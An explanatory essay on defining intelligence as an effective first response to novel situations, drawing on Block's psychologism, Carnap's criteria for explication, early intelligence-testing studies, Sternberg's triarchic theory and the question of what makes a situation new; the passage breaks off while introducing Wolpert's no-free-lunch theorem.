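# Defining intelligence by the response to novelty, and whether behaviour or internal mechanism decides it

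## What a definition of intelligence has to settle

Intelligence is the ability, or group of abilities, that people have in mind when they call a person, an animal or a machine clever. Psychologists test for it in people, ethologists compare it across species, and computer scientists try to build it. Researchers have proposed many definitions over about a century but have not agreed on one.

Some definitions tie intelligence to novelty. They count a system (a person, a crow, a computer program) as intelligent to the degree that it responds effectively to situations that are new to it, before it has had a chance to learn from them. Other definitions appeal to the reward a system collects, how far it pushes events towards the outcomes it prefers, or the range of its observable behaviour. For all of these definitions, philosophers also disagree about whether the right behaviour is enough for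 intelligence or whether it also matters what goes on inside the system to produce that behaviour.

People in these debates often talk past one another, because "intelligent" has more than one sense and "behaviour" covers more than one thing.

### Whether something thinks, and how well

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block separates two senses of "intelligent". The classifying sense applies to anything that thinks or reasons at all, while the comparative sense ranks one thing against others, as when a teacher calls one pupil more intelligent than another. Block's example is a man with a prodigious memory and very little wit who memorises brilliant philosophical remarks that other people wrote for him. He is not intelligent in the comparative sense. But if he wants to seem clever and has worked out that memorising the remarks will achieve this, he is reasoning, and so he is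 intelligent in the classifying sense.

A definition can settle how to rank things by intelligence, or which things count as intelligent, without settling both. One that calls things "intelligent to the degree that" they meet some condition might rank a thermostat slightly above a stone and leave open whether either of them thinks. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The test separates machines that pass from those that fail, but it does not rank the ones that pass.

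If intelligence comes in degrees, a definition has to settle whether systems at the bottom of the scale count as intelligent. In *Intelligent Behaviour*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo describes two options and prefers the first, which is to set an admittedly vague threshold below which a system does not count as intelligent. The second is to accept that nearly every organism and machine is intelligent to some small degree.

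### What a system does, would do and could do

Performance is what a system did on some occasion. It is a poor basis for defining intelligence, because a program might pass an hour of questioning by luck, and a person might never get the chance to show what she can do.

A system's disposition is what it would do given each possible input. Block writes it, to a first approximation, as a possibly endless list of conditionals: if input *i*₁ occurs, the system emits output *o*₁; if *i*₂ occurs, it emits *o*₂; and so on. Defining intelligence as a disposition to answer well rules out a program that passes by luck, because it would have failed on most of the questions it wasn't asked. But the definition also wrongly rules out an intelligent person who has decided to feign stupidity, since she would answer every question badly and so has no disposition to answer well.

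A capacity is what a system could do if internal conditions such as motivation were right. The conditionals that describe it therefore mention internal states as well as inputs, in the form "if the system is in internal state *s* and receives input *i*, it emits *o*". Someone paralysed by a drug still has the capacity to answer sensibly, since she would answer if her muscles worked. So does someone feigning stupidity, who would answer well if she wanted to. For a machine, the internal condition may be as simple as an intact fuse.

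Whether something has a capacity depends on which internal conditions we allow to vary. If any change is allowed, everything has every capacity. Block points out that surgeons might conceivably implant a womb in a man, but this does not give the man, as he is, the capacity to bear children. Similarly, a child who could solve differential equations after six years of study cannot solve them now. A definition based on responses *before* learning has to exclude the effects of future study from the conditions that may vary, while including wakefulness, motivation and working limbs. Block calls his own account of the distinction very sketchy, and it does not fix exactly where the line falls.

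### The thing and the evidence for it

A definition of intelligence states what intelligence is, while evidence gives a reason to believe that a particular system has it. The two are easy to confuse because behaviour is nearly always the evidence, and some psychologists have merged them on purpose. Edwin Boring held that intelligence, so far as anyone can measure it, is what intelligence tests test. This is an operational definition, which identifies a thing with the procedure for measuring it.

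Block objects that such definitions make the test infallible. If intelligence is just a high score, nobody can sensibly ask whether one candidate failed because she had a fever, or whether another passed because he had seen the answers, yet people do ask these questions, often with good reason.

Block also tells a story about Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's move onto the second board, then copies the second's reply onto the first, and continues until the games end. In effect the grandmasters are playing each other. Jones, who found the method in a comic book, is certain either to win one game and lose the other or to draw both, which would be a remarkable result for an amateur. Good play against grandmasters is normally strong evidence of skill at chess, but here it is evidence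 of the grandmasters' skill. An onlooker can discover this only by learning how Jones chose his moves.

In a later essay, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block adds that "definition" itself has two meanings. Any speaker can define the word "water" without investigation, as the colourless, tasteless liquid in lakes and seas, but defining the substance as H₂O took chemistry. Imagined cases are a fair test of the first sort of definition, while the second needs investigation. Block thinks that intelligence, unlike water, is a functional kind, like a mousetrap or a gene, defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. Human genes consist of DNA, but Martian genes might not. If he is right, a complete account of the human brain would show how intelligence works in people, but not what it has to be made of elsewhere.

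### Two ways to add

Two devices that add whole numbers from 0 to 99 show the difference between behaviour and mechanism. Each has a keypad for entering two numbers and a window that displays the sum.

The first device stores a list of sums. The range contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers, and the maker worked out the sum of each pair beforehand. When someone enters a pair, the device finds it in the list and displays the sum beside it. A list like this, which pairs each possible input with a ready-made output, is called a lookup table.

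The second device carries digits, as children learn to do at school. For 47 + 85 it adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1. Then it adds 4, 8 and the carried 1 to get 13, and the window shows 132.

A device's input-output function pairs every possible input with the output the device would give. The two devices have the same function for numbers from 0 to 99. If they also answer equally fast, pressing keys within that range can't tell them apart. They differ in mechanism, the internal process that produces the outputs.

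The two devices give different results outside the table's range. The table has no entry for 347 + 285, while the carrying device repeats its step once more and displays 632. A table for numbers up to 999 would need a million entries, and each further digit would multiply its size by 100. The carrying device needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for the carry, however long the numbers are, provided it has room to write them. It may well store answers too, but it stores few and combines them to reach sums that nobody put into it. Generalisation means responding correctly to cases that differ from those a system was given.

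Now suppose that both keypads accept only two digits per number. No input could then reveal the difference, but anyone who opened the cases would see it. Neither adder is intelligent, but the dispute over intelligence raises the same problem. A behavioural definition refers only to actual or possible behaviour, so it has to treat two such systems alike. Block defends the opposing view, which he named psychologism, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. His argument uses a lookup table large enough to cover an hour of conversation.

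"Mechanism" needs refining, because a process can be described at more than one level. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of University of Edinburgh course notes, illustrates them with a cash register. The top level is what the machine computes, which is addition. The middle level is the procedure, such as starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. The bottom level is the wires and transistors. The two adders match at the top level but differ in procedure. Two carrying adders, one electrical and one hydraulic, would use the same procedure and differ only in their parts.

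When philosophers argue about whether mechanism matters to intelligence, by "mechanism" they usually mean the procedure. Block describes two multipliers whose inputs and outputs are decimal numbers. One works in decimal throughout, and the other converts to binary, multiplies, and converts back. He counts these as different computations even though their input-output functions are identical. For the smallest and simplest components, however, he accepts that only the input-output function counts. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, may consist of switches and an electromagnet or, in one of his drawings, of a cat and three hungry mice.

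### What makes one definition better than another

Nobody can look up the correct definition of intelligence, so the parties need a way to compare candidates. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced similar confusion over "probability", offered one. He used the term "explication" for turning a "more or less inexact concept into an exact one", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought it made little sense to call an explication right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory by four criteria.

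Carnap's first criterion is similarity to ordinary use. The new concept should fit most of the cases in which people used the old one, though Carnap allowed large departures. For example, zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, which made the word "fish" more useful. The second criterion is exactness, which requires rules for applying the concept that are clear enough to connect it with the rest of science. The third is fruitfulness, or how many general laws the concept helps to state. The last is simplicity, which Carnap used mainly to choose between concepts that do equally well on the other three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, similarity keeps the new concept on the same subject as the old one, and the other three criteria make the replacement worthwhile.

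Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies these criteria to six definitions to find one that allows fair comparisons between people and AI systems. The definition of intelligence as IQ score shows how the criteria can conflict. It has been very fruitful for people, since scores on different kinds of test correlate with one another and with success at school. But it does less well on similarity, because infants, dogs and people who cannot read the questions have no score, and few would conclude that they have no intelligence. Average scores have also risen by 5 to 25 points per generation, and many scholars doubt that people have become cleverer at that rate. Boring knew that his definition was narrow but thought it worthwhile anyway.

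Chen doubts even the definition's fruitfulness when the subject is a machine. Developers can train a system on each part of the test separately, and its training data may contain material close to the questions, so a high score may not predict how well the system does on anything else. A definition's fruitfulness therefore seems to depend on which systems one wants to compare.

Coelho Mollo starts from a different need, a notion that psychologists, ethologists and AI researchers could share. He sets out five desiderata:

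- Species-neutrality: the definition should not favour one species in advance, as it would if language or chess were the standard.
- Origin-neutrality: it should not favour evolved systems over built ones, or the reverse.
- Multiple realisability: it should not favour one kind of underlying mechanism in advance, since quite different mechanisms may give rise to intelligence.
- Epistemic distinctiveness: it should pick out something that neighbouring notions, such as cognition and rationality, do not already cover.
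- Responsiveness to scientific practice: it should refine the way researchers already use the word, without simply accepting whatever they say.

The last of these is close to Carnap's similarity, but with scientists in place of ordinary speakers. Distinctiveness is related to his fruitfulness, and it also explains why Coelho Mollo wants a threshold. Bacteria and plants may be cognitive systems if cognition is understood broadly, and he thinks calling them slightly intelligent as well adds little.

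The three neutrality conditions bear directly on the dispute over behaviour and mechanism. Coelho Mollo writes that they "invite" a purely behavioural characterisation, and he gives one based on behaviour that is general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. Accepting multiple realisability as a condition on definitions therefore favours the behavioural side from the outset. He acknowledges that later work might show that intelligence requires one particular organisation, in which case this condition would have to be dropped.

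The invitation is also weaker than it may look. Block imagines Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and make films that humans enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms are very unlike ours. He says flatly that denying their intelligence would be chauvinism. One can agree with him and still rule out a lookup table, because excluding one kind of process does not mean requiring another. Multiple realisability counts against definitions that require a humanlike mechanism. It does not obviously count against a definition that excludes one mechanism and allows many others, unless "in advance" is read so strictly that no mechanism could ever be excluded.

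Similarity to ordinary use, however, seems to favour defining intelligence by internal mechanism. People stop calling Jones a genius when they learn how he chose his moves, even though the moves are just as good.

Block and Coelho Mollo also disagree about how much a single counterexample can prove. Block draws a comparison with a definition of "life" that turned out to count paper clips as alive. He argues that one could reject it immediately without having a better definition to offer. That is fair if the definition was meant to capture the concept, but Coelho Mollo intends his characterisation as a working guide to the signs of intelligence. He expects it to fail in contrived cases, and would give it up only if it stopped being useful for the animals and machines that researchers study or could realistically build.

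## Intelligence as an effective first response to a new situation

Under the novelty definition, a system is intelligent to the degree that its first responses are effective across a range of situations new to it. No author is known to have put it in exactly these words. It is a template assembled from several psychologists' definitions, and anyone who applies it has to specify details such as which situations to include.

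In symbols, take *n* situations that are new to a system. Let *p*₁ be the probability that its first response to situation 1 is effective, *p*₂ the same for situation 2, and so on. Give each situation a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1. The system's score is then

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

With equal weights, the score is the expected share of new situations that the system handles at the first attempt. "New" is the hardest word to define, but roughly, a situation is new to a system if nothing the system has met, stored or inherited covers it.

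A response is effective if it serves the goal it is judged by more often than a chance response would. Originality is therefore not enough: bowing to an unfamiliar gate latch may be new, but it doesn't open the gate. A clever person who pretends to be stupid responds badly by the examiner's goal and well by her own, so a score means little unless the goal is stated.

The first response is what a system does in a situation before it gets any feedback from that situation. This excludes improvement through trial and error or correction, but the system may still think before it responds and use any prior knowledge. If a chess player thinks for half an hour before making a move, that move is still her first response to the position.

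"Range" excludes one brilliant success, and also repeated success at only one kind of problem. A person who solves unfamiliar chess problems and nothing else has a talent for chess. But the schema does not specify which problems the range includes or how to weight them. If the range included ninety chess problems and ten others, all weighted equally, the result would mostly measure skill at chess.

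### New problems in early psychology

The German psychologist William Stern defined intelligence as "general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life" in *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence*, which he finished in 1912. He used "general" to distinguish intelligence from talent, which he tied to a particular material. He thought psychologists had to define intelligence before choosing tests for it, so his definition was a starting point more than a finding. In one of his studies, he asked three teachers to estimate the intelligence of the same school class, and their judgements agreed well. This suggests that the teachers were responding to something real in the pupils, but it doesn't show that they were responding to adaptability to new problems. An early reviewer complained that Stern had examined the tests critically but had given too little critical attention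 to the concept of intelligence.

More direct evidence on novelty came from Ohio in 1915. In *The Factor of Experience In Intelligence Testing*, Pintner and Paterson studied people in an institution for the "feebleminded", the period's word for people with intellectual disabilities. They compared people of different ages who had the same mental age on the Binet-Simon scale, then the usual intelligence test. They had found in earlier work that the older people were much better at naming the days of the week and the months of the year. The younger people did better on two less familiar tasks.

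One task was the Knox cube test, in which the examiner taps four cubes and the subject copies the sequence. Of the 320 people who took it, those under 15 with a mental age of five copied an average of 2.35 sequences out of ten, while those over 21 with the same mental age copied 1.14. In the other task, 179 people each had five minutes to assemble seven pieces into the profile of a head. At a mental age of nine, 71% of those under 15 succeeded, compared with 36% of those over 21, although few who took this test were under 15.

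Pintner and Paterson concluded that daily experience had inflated the older people's mental ages, and that the tests that called for adaptation to new situations were the true tests of intelligence. Their colleague J. E. Wallace Wallin had instead explained similar results by the experience of children, who handle blocks and puzzles at school and so might have found these tasks less new. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include what each person had done before. They do suggest that experience helps with some test items far more than with others. The claim that the items experience helps least are the ones that measure intelligence came from Stern's definition, not from the scores.

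In the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, psychologists set out their definitions of intelligence. Colvin called Stern's definition somewhat too narrow and preferred to equate intelligence with the capacity to learn. Pintner stayed close to Stern, defining intelligence as an ability to adapt adequately to "relatively new situations in life". He thought this ability implied ease in breaking old habits and forming new ones, so his definition also involves learning.

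Lightner Witmer came closest to the schema. In *Intelligence?*, Witmer (1922) defined intelligence as "the ability to solve a new problem" and measured it by whether the performance succeeded. His version of the range condition was that a person's intelligence is general in proportion to the area over which this ability is spread. But he allowed several attempts, and wrote that intelligence is inversely proportional to the number of errors before success, "provided the errors are not too few". A perfect first response earns the highest mark under the schema, but Witmer also treated it as a reason for suspicion, because someone who made no errors might have known the answer beforehand.

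Later definitions also refer to novelty without requiring that the response be the first one. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions. W. V. Bingham's, from 1937, is the ability of an organism "to solve new problems". James Drever's, from 1952, covers people who can already respond adaptively to a novel situation and also those who can "learn to do so". The schema excludes this second group. It differs from most earlier definitions in requiring that the response come before any feedback, and this is the requirement that most needs defending.

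### Fluid intelligence and automatic skill

In 1963 Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into crystallised intelligence, the ability to accumulate and recall knowledge, and fluid intelligence, the ability to learn new skills and apply knowledge in new situations. A vocabulary test draws mainly on crystallised intelligence, while finding the rule that connects a set of unfamiliar shapes draws mainly on fluid intelligence.

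Scores on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of knowledge. Fluid reasoning also begins to decline fairly early in adult life, while vocabulary holds up for decades. These findings are good evidence that coping with the unfamiliar is partly separate from knowing a lot. They don't show that only the former is intelligence, and Cattell called both intelligence. His fluid intelligence also includes learning new skills, so even that is broader than an effective first response to a new situation.

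Robert Sternberg, a psychologist at Yale, gave novelty a place in a larger theory of intelligence. His *Toward a triarchic theory of human intelligence* (1984) divides the theory into three subtheories. The contextual subtheory concerns how people adapt to their surroundings, shape them or choose new ones. The componential subtheory concerns mental processes, such as those used in planning and learning. The two-facet subtheory connects these outer and inner sides. In a short 1986 summary, *A Triarchic Theory of Human Intelligence*, Sternberg described it as concerning the points in a person's experience with a task at which intelligence matters most. These are when the task is new and when the person is making the skill automatic, so that it no longer takes deliberate thought.

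A learner driver shows both of Sternberg's facets. On her first day she has to work out what to do at a junction she has never seen, and over the next months she stops having to think about the gears. The schema covers her response to the junction but not her growing ease with the gears, so on Sternberg's theory it is correct about one facet but incomplete.

Sternberg also thought that the best test items would be only moderately novel. Sternberg and Gastel (1989), in *If dancers ate their shoes*, tested the novelty part of the theory by giving 60 Yale undergraduates 216 verbal reasoning problems each. Half the problems came with a premise to accept as true, and half of these premises were false in the real world. For example, students told to assume that the hand is the organ of hearing had to complete "eye is to blinding as hand is to …". The right answer was "deafening", but without the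 premise it would have been "numbing".

The students also took five standard ability tests. Their scores on the problems correlated with their scores on those tests, mainly the tests of fluid rather than crystallised ability, and the problems with premises measured fluid ability better than those without. This fits the theory, but the support is weaker than it first appears, because comparing problems with and without premises is only loosely a comparison between new and familiar. Of the 108 problems with premises, 54 had familiar premises such as "chalk is used for writing", and a strange premise changed the correct answer in only 27. A correlation with existing tests of fluid ability also can't show that those tests measure the whole of intelligence.

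### Two systems that the definitions rank differently

An example with numbers makes it easier to see how much the word "first" matters. Suppose two systems each make ten attempts at each of 100 new puzzles, with feedback after every attempt.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on first attempts | 60% | 20% |
| Success on tenth attempts | 70% | 95% |
| Learning gain | 10 points | 75 points |

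A ranks higher on first response, while B ranks higher on final skill and learning gain. The ranking by total successes depends on when the counting stops. If each system improves by equal steps over ten attempts, A averages 6.5 successes per puzzle and B averages 5.75. If their success rates then stay at 70% and 95%, B's total equals A's after thirteen attempts and exceeds it from the fourteenth.

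A good practical reason to rank A higher is that many situations allow only one attempt. A driver whose brakes fail on a hill has one chance to respond, and an animal that responds badly to a new predator may not get a second. The theoretical reason is that by the tenth attempt, feedback has supplied part of the answer, and a very simple process can turn feedback into success. If each puzzle offers five possible moves, one of them correct, a device could try the moves in turn and then repeat whichever one worked. It would succeed 20% of the time on first attempts and 100% of the time by the fifth. Its learning gain would be larger than B's, through elimination alone.

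The case for B starts from what people admire. Nobody plays a violin concerto well at the first attempt, and a person who begins every job badly but masters it within a week seems at least as clever as one who begins passably and never improves. Several of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected favour B, including W. F. Dearborn's capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", Herbert Woodrow's "the capacity to acquire capacity", and the AI researcher Roger Schank's "intelligence means getting better over time".

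B's supporters can also argue that A may have scored 60% because it had practised for years on similar puzzles, while B had seen nothing like them. François Chollet starts from this concern in his measure of intelligence, which rates how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill.

The schema gives a definite ranking, but the percentages alone do not show which system deserves the higher rank. How well the ranking reflects intelligence also depends on the number of possible moves and on what each system already knew. If each puzzle has five possible moves, B's 20% on first attempts is no better than chance, and eliminating failed moves would explain its improvement. If there are a million, 20% is far above chance, and trying moves one by one could not bring B to 95% within ten attempts. A's lead also means more if both systems began with the same knowledge.

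### Does the definition ignore expertise?

Chess grandmasters and experienced surgeons spend most of their working day on situations that closely resemble ones they have met before. *Intelligence and Competency*, an unsigned note from the Orange County Science Institute, uses this as an objection to defining intelligence by the response to novelty. It cites an estimate that chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 stored patterns, and argues that if intelligence requires novelty, more expert people must be less intelligent.

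That conclusion does not follow, because leaving familiar situations out of the score does not count them against anyone. A grandmaster's stored patterns also help her in positions she has never seen, and under the schema she gets full credit for those. She is denied credit only for repeating what she already knows, which agrees with some ordinary judgements. Few people would call Block's memoriser clever for reciting other people's remarks, however well he recites them.

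A better version of the objection is that as people learn, fewer situations are new to them, and those that remain tend to be the hard ones. Suppose a chess master has already met 90 of 100 positions. The other ten are difficult, and she solves five of them, which gives her 50%. All 100 are new to a beginner, who solves 55, but none of the difficult ten. If each player is scored on whatever is new to her, the beginner scores higher, although the master solves five of the ten positions that are new to both and the beginner solves none. Anyone using the schema to rank systems therefore needs to compare them only on situations that are new to all of them, which may leave few situations to use when one system has seen almost everything.

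### Does it ignore learning?

Colvin preferred to define intelligence as the capacity to learn because he thought Stern's definition put too much weight on problems, and so gave too little credit to animals that learn only by trial and error. An animal that blunders into every wall of a new maze, and after a few runs goes straight to the food, has surely done something intelligent, even though its first response would not count as intelligent.

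A defender of the schema can reply that it counts learning when the learning improves first responses to later situations. If system B learns something general from its 100 puzzles, it will do better on its first attempts at the next 100, and its score will rise. A score therefore describes a system at a particular time, and scores recorded over months would show how well the system's learning carries over to new situations. This reply covers much of what people value in learning, but not learning that helps only in the situation where it took place, which may be the only kind the animal in the maze achieved.

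Colvin also argued that even sustained, logical thinking is a learned habit, and that every mental test assumes the people taking it have had a common opportunity to learn what it requires. If he is right, a first response always depends partly on earlier learning, which is a problem for anyone who defines intelligence by first responses. We can compare two people's intelligence this way only if they had similar opportunities to learn. Such opportunities are hard to arrange for two schoolchildren and much harder for a child and a machine.

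One proposal from online discussion of AI addresses the problem by separating three terms. "Competence" is the ability to achieve goals in an environment, "understanding" is the models of the world that turn observations into actions, and "intelligence" is the process that builds and revises those models. A person who loses her legs can achieve fewer of her goals in most environments, so she is less competent but no less intelligent. Under these definitions, an effective first response shows competence and probably understanding. Intelligence shows in how that understanding grows, which seems to favour B.

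The point about legs is fair. If two systems have different bodies, the schema may end up measuring their limbs, so a comparison has to allow for what each can physically do. But the proposal has trouble with a case that a reader raised, in which a hunter-gatherer wants fruit from a thorny tree. He can't climb it as he usually would, so he knocks the fruit down with a long branch from another tree. The proposal's author replied that the man could do this by combining things he already knew about branches and loose objects, without revising any of his models. His solution would then involve no intelligence in the proposed sense. Yet it is about as clear a case of intelligence as ordinary usage contains, and the author conceded that people would commonly call it intelligent. If similarity to ordinary use matters, as it did for Carnap, the schema handles this case better than the proposal does,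 but it handles the maze worse.

### Can a first response succeed by luck?

*Intelligence and Competency* argues formally that a definition by novelty counts a randomly acting system as intelligent, because such a system has a nonzero chance of solving any problem, including a new one. The same note mostly answers this objection by observing that competence implies reliability, not just one lucky success.

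In 1922, Witmer argued that a single unlikely success was not enough to diagnose a child as intelligent. His clinic used a formboard, a puzzle in which a child fits eleven blocks into matching holes. About 25% of three-year-olds could do it, at most half of four-year-olds, and practically every six-year-old. If nothing else is known about a three-year-old, the odds are therefore three to one against success. For Witmer, calling a child intelligent meant expecting her to succeed in a significantly large number of performances where failure is more likely than success.

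The schema deals with luck in a similar way, by requiring a success rate above chance across a range of situations. If a guesser has a 20% chance of solving each puzzle, the probability that it solves 12 or more out of 20, at least matching A's rate, is about one in 10,000. Luck is therefore a much worse explanation of many successes than of one.

The two replies use different baselines. Witmer's odds come from other children, so the same performance would mean less if formboards became common in nurseries. Chance in the schema is what random responses would achieve, which doesn't depend on how well others perform. The schema is better suited to comparing a child with a crow or a program, because no natural peer group contains all three. But someone has to list the possible responses, and outside games and tests that list is often a matter of judgement.

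A program that used brute force, simulating every possible move before acting and then choosing one that worked, would satisfy the schema. Its first response would be reliably effective, because it would make all its errors inside the simulation. Someone who thinks such a program lacks intelligence is objecting to how it found the answer. Adjusting the schema for chance would not meet that objection, because the program does not succeed by luck.

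### When the best first move is a probe

Sometimes the best thing to do in a new situation is to find out more about it. A doctor faced with strange symptoms orders a blood test, which does not itself treat the patient. If the schema counts only immediate success, ordering the test rates as no more intelligent than doing nothing.

A guessing game illustrates the difficulty. One player thinks of a number from 1 to 100, and the other has seven guesses to find it, hearing "higher" or "lower" after each wrong one. The best opening guess is about 50, because 50 leaves at most 50 numbers, and a player who keeps halving what remains is certain to finish in time. An opening guess of 1 usually leaves 99 numbers, and the six remaining guesses can guarantee success for at most 63. Yet 1 and 50 each have a 1% chance of being right, so they are equally good if judged only by immediate success.

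In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020), the computer scientist Kristinn Thórisson comments on Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, which he paraphrases as "autonomous handling of novelty". In his view, the purpose of intelligence is to work out what knowledge is needed and then produce it. A system in a new situation nearly always lacks some of the relevant knowledge, so on this account a good probe is a central case of intelligence, and a definition that scored it at zero would be badly wrong.

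The natural fix is to count a first response as effective if it raises the probability of eventually reaching the goal. Guessing 50 then beats guessing 1, and the blood test beats doing nothing. But the value of a guess or test depends on how the system uses the result. A guess of 50 doesn't help a player who ignores the answer. A score that accounts for how well each system uses the result is measuring responses to feedback, which the word "first" was meant to exclude.

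Counting the system's whole plan as its first response does not help either. Before the first guess, a player may decide to guess 75 next if the answer is "higher" and 25 if it is "lower". But before its first attempt, system B is also disposed to change its behaviour in some way after each possible result. If such dispositions count as part of the first response, so does everything B later learns, and the contrast between A and B disappears.

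A more workable rule is to judge each opening move by how likely a competent player, the same one for every move, would be to reach the goal from there. This rule credits 50 as a good first guess in the guessing game and keeps the system's own later learning out of the score. But for tasks that call for exploration, nobody can apply the schema without first deciding what counts as competent play, which is easy in a guessing game but much harder in a hospital.

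## What makes a situation new

In the schema, a "new" situation could mean at least three things: one the system has never met before, one it has no stored or inherited response to, or one it has no rule for solving. Even a simple adding machine regularly handles situations that are new in the first and weakest sense. The third sense is the strictest, and taken literally it implies that no system ever handles a new situation.

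### Never met before

Suppose someone enters a sum that the carrying device has never been given, such as 4,817 + 2,936. The device carries digits as usual and displays 7,753. If a situation is new to a system whenever the system has not encountered it before, the device responds effectively to millions of new situations at the first attempt. Few people would call it intelligent for that, so this definition of "new" is too weak.

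In *Kinds of Intelligence*, the philosopher Marta Halina describes the desert ant, which searches for food hundreds of metres from its nest and then runs straight home, even from a spot it has never visited before. If someone moves the ant and its food before it sets off for home, it runs the direction and distance that would have taken it home from the old spot, then starts searching for the nest. The ant's method works for any number of journeys it has never made, but it fails when someone changes the starting point.

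### No stored or inherited response

A baby blinks the first time a puff of air hits its eye. The response is effective and the situation is new to the baby, but the response comes from evolution. Under a definition of intelligence based only on the baby's lifetime, the blink would count as an intelligent response to something new.

*Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (Obelisk Team, 2025) therefore sets a higher standard. It describes intelligent organisms as able to solve problems they have not met in their lifetime or their evolution. An AI system's training can play the role of both lifetime and evolution, which is one reason researchers worry about test questions leaking into training data.

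This meaning excludes the blink but not the sum, because the carrying device has no stored answer to 4,817 + 2,936 and calculates one using its rule for carrying.

### No rule that solves it

To exclude the sum as well, the definition has to count a situation as new only if no rule the system already has would solve it. Addition in base eight, where a column carries at eight instead of ten, would still be new to a system that only has the base-ten rule. The carrying device would add 47 and 65 as usual and display 112. A girl who has just heard of base eight might realise that her old rule doesn't work, change it to carry at eight, and get the correct answer, 134.

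A sceptic could reply that she had a broader rule all along, such as "when the number system changes, change the point at which you carry". But a sceptic could make the same kind of reply in every case. A computer program's code exists before the program is given a problem, so if all of that code counts as a rule the program already has, no problem it solves is new to it. The same may be true of people, if human thinking also follows fixed procedures at some level.

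Psychologists usually use a looser standard. Beckmann, Birney and Sternberg (2024), in *A Novel Approach to Measuring an Old Construct*, quote a current definition of fluid reasoning as deliberate, flexible control of attention to solve problems that a person cannot solve by relying "exclusively on previously learned habits, schemas, and scripts". Because of the word "exclusively", a problem can still count as new if the girl uses what she knows about carrying, as long as that knowledge alone is not enough to solve it.

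Adapted to the schema, this means that a situation is new to a system if none of the system's existing responses or rules solves it unchanged, so the system has to alter them or combine them in a way that none of them prescribes. Very general habits, such as imagining the results of an action before taking it, can't count as rules here, because then no situation that a system solved by thinking would count as new. How general a habit must be before it stops counting as a rule is a matter of judgement, and nobody seems to have a precise test.

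The Obelisk Team found a way to control this kind of newness, at least in a simulated world. They trained a neural network to act in a grid containing zombies that harm it, "angels" that kill zombies on contact, doors, and single-use blocks that can either kill a zombie or break a door. Training tasks could include any of these elements, even most of them at once, but never all of them. The test combined them all. Zombies roamed around the agent, the angels were behind one door and a cow behind another, and there was only one block. The best plan was to use the block to break the angels' door and let the angels kill the zombies.

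The agent made three simulated attempts in its own learned model of the world, then one real attempt of 30 steps. As training went on, its score on the real attempt rose while its score on the first simulated attempt fell, which suggests that it was learning to use the simulations. Its final score was still well below the best possible.

The design guarantees that the agent had never practised on the full combination, which no one can guarantee for a child or a crow. But the agent may still have had a broad rule for such cases, because the researchers had chosen training tasks on which simulating first improved the score. Whether the test was new therefore depends on whether "simulate first" is a rule or a way of thinking. It seems more natural to call it a way of thinking, in which case the agent responded to something new, though not very well.

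### Degrees of newness

Situations vary in how much they share with what a system already knows. Someone who takes the same bus every morning needs only to recall when it leaves. At the other extreme, someone faced with a sealed box and two identical buttons, one of which opens it, can only guess, and greater intelligence would not help. A bus timetable in a foreign city lies in between. The words may be unfamiliar, but a traveller who recognises the columns of times can usually work out the rest.

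The Norwegian psychologist Kjell Raaheim placed problems in this middle region. In his account, a person faces a problem when a familiar situation has some deviating elements, but the situation no longer counts as a problem once they can't recognise any familiar pattern in it. People use intelligence to work on past experience until what first seemed new fits into a familiar class of situations. Moderately unfamiliar tasks should therefore test intelligence best, since pure recall doesn't require it and past experience can't help with a task that has nothing in common with it. Sternberg and Gastel cite Raaheim in support of the view that dealing with relative novelty is a crucial part of intelligence.

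The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Sternberg and Gastel compared familiar premises with strange ones, and a comparison of two levels can't show that the best level is in the middle. Any advantage of moderate novelty could also be due to difficulty alone. If 50 of 100 people solve a test item, it separates 2,500 pairs of people in which one solved it and the other didn't. If 90 solve it, it separates 900 pairs, and if everyone or no one solves it, it separates none. Items of medium difficulty are therefore the most informative, whatever makes them difficult, and a task can be difficult without being new, such as multiplying long numbers in one's head. To support Raaheim, a study would have to vary novelty while keeping difficulty constant.

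Raaheim also insisted that any analysis must start with how the person interprets the situation. He concluded that nobody can measure individual differences in intelligence directly, and that a test can at best predict future intelligent behaviour. That may be too pessimistic, but testers do face the problem that the same puzzle may be familiar to one person and new to another.

People can also misjudge how new a situation is. Beckmann and colleagues call novelty "ostensible" when a task looks unfamiliar but existing skills are enough, as when a pupil has to find the price of one "glorp" given the price of twelve. They call it "obscured" when a task looks familiar but needs a new approach. A visitor from Paris who looks left for traffic before crossing a London street, where it comes from the right, faces obscured novelty, and so, in a way, does the ant that someone moved. Novelty is "honest"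 when a task both looks new and is new. They suggest that conventional tests of fluid intelligence may cover honest novelty but give people little occasion to break out of a routine that has stopped working. If so, a high score on such tests is weak evidence of how well a person copes when a situation changes without obvious signs.

Part of coping with a new situation is seeing which of its strange features matter. In an earlier experiment that Sternberg and Gastel describe, pupils in grades 6 to 8 solved analogies after reading a premise that was either familiar or strange. Gifted pupils gave less attention than the others to strange premises that were irrelevant to the answer, but the two groups did not differ in their attention to relevant ones.

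### Why a wholly new problem leaves only guessing

In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert stated this idea mathematically in what he called a "no free lunch" theorem. Here, a learner is any procedure that is given some cases and predicts others. Wolpert showed that if we average over all possible problems, weighted equally, all learners are equally accurate on the cases they were not given.

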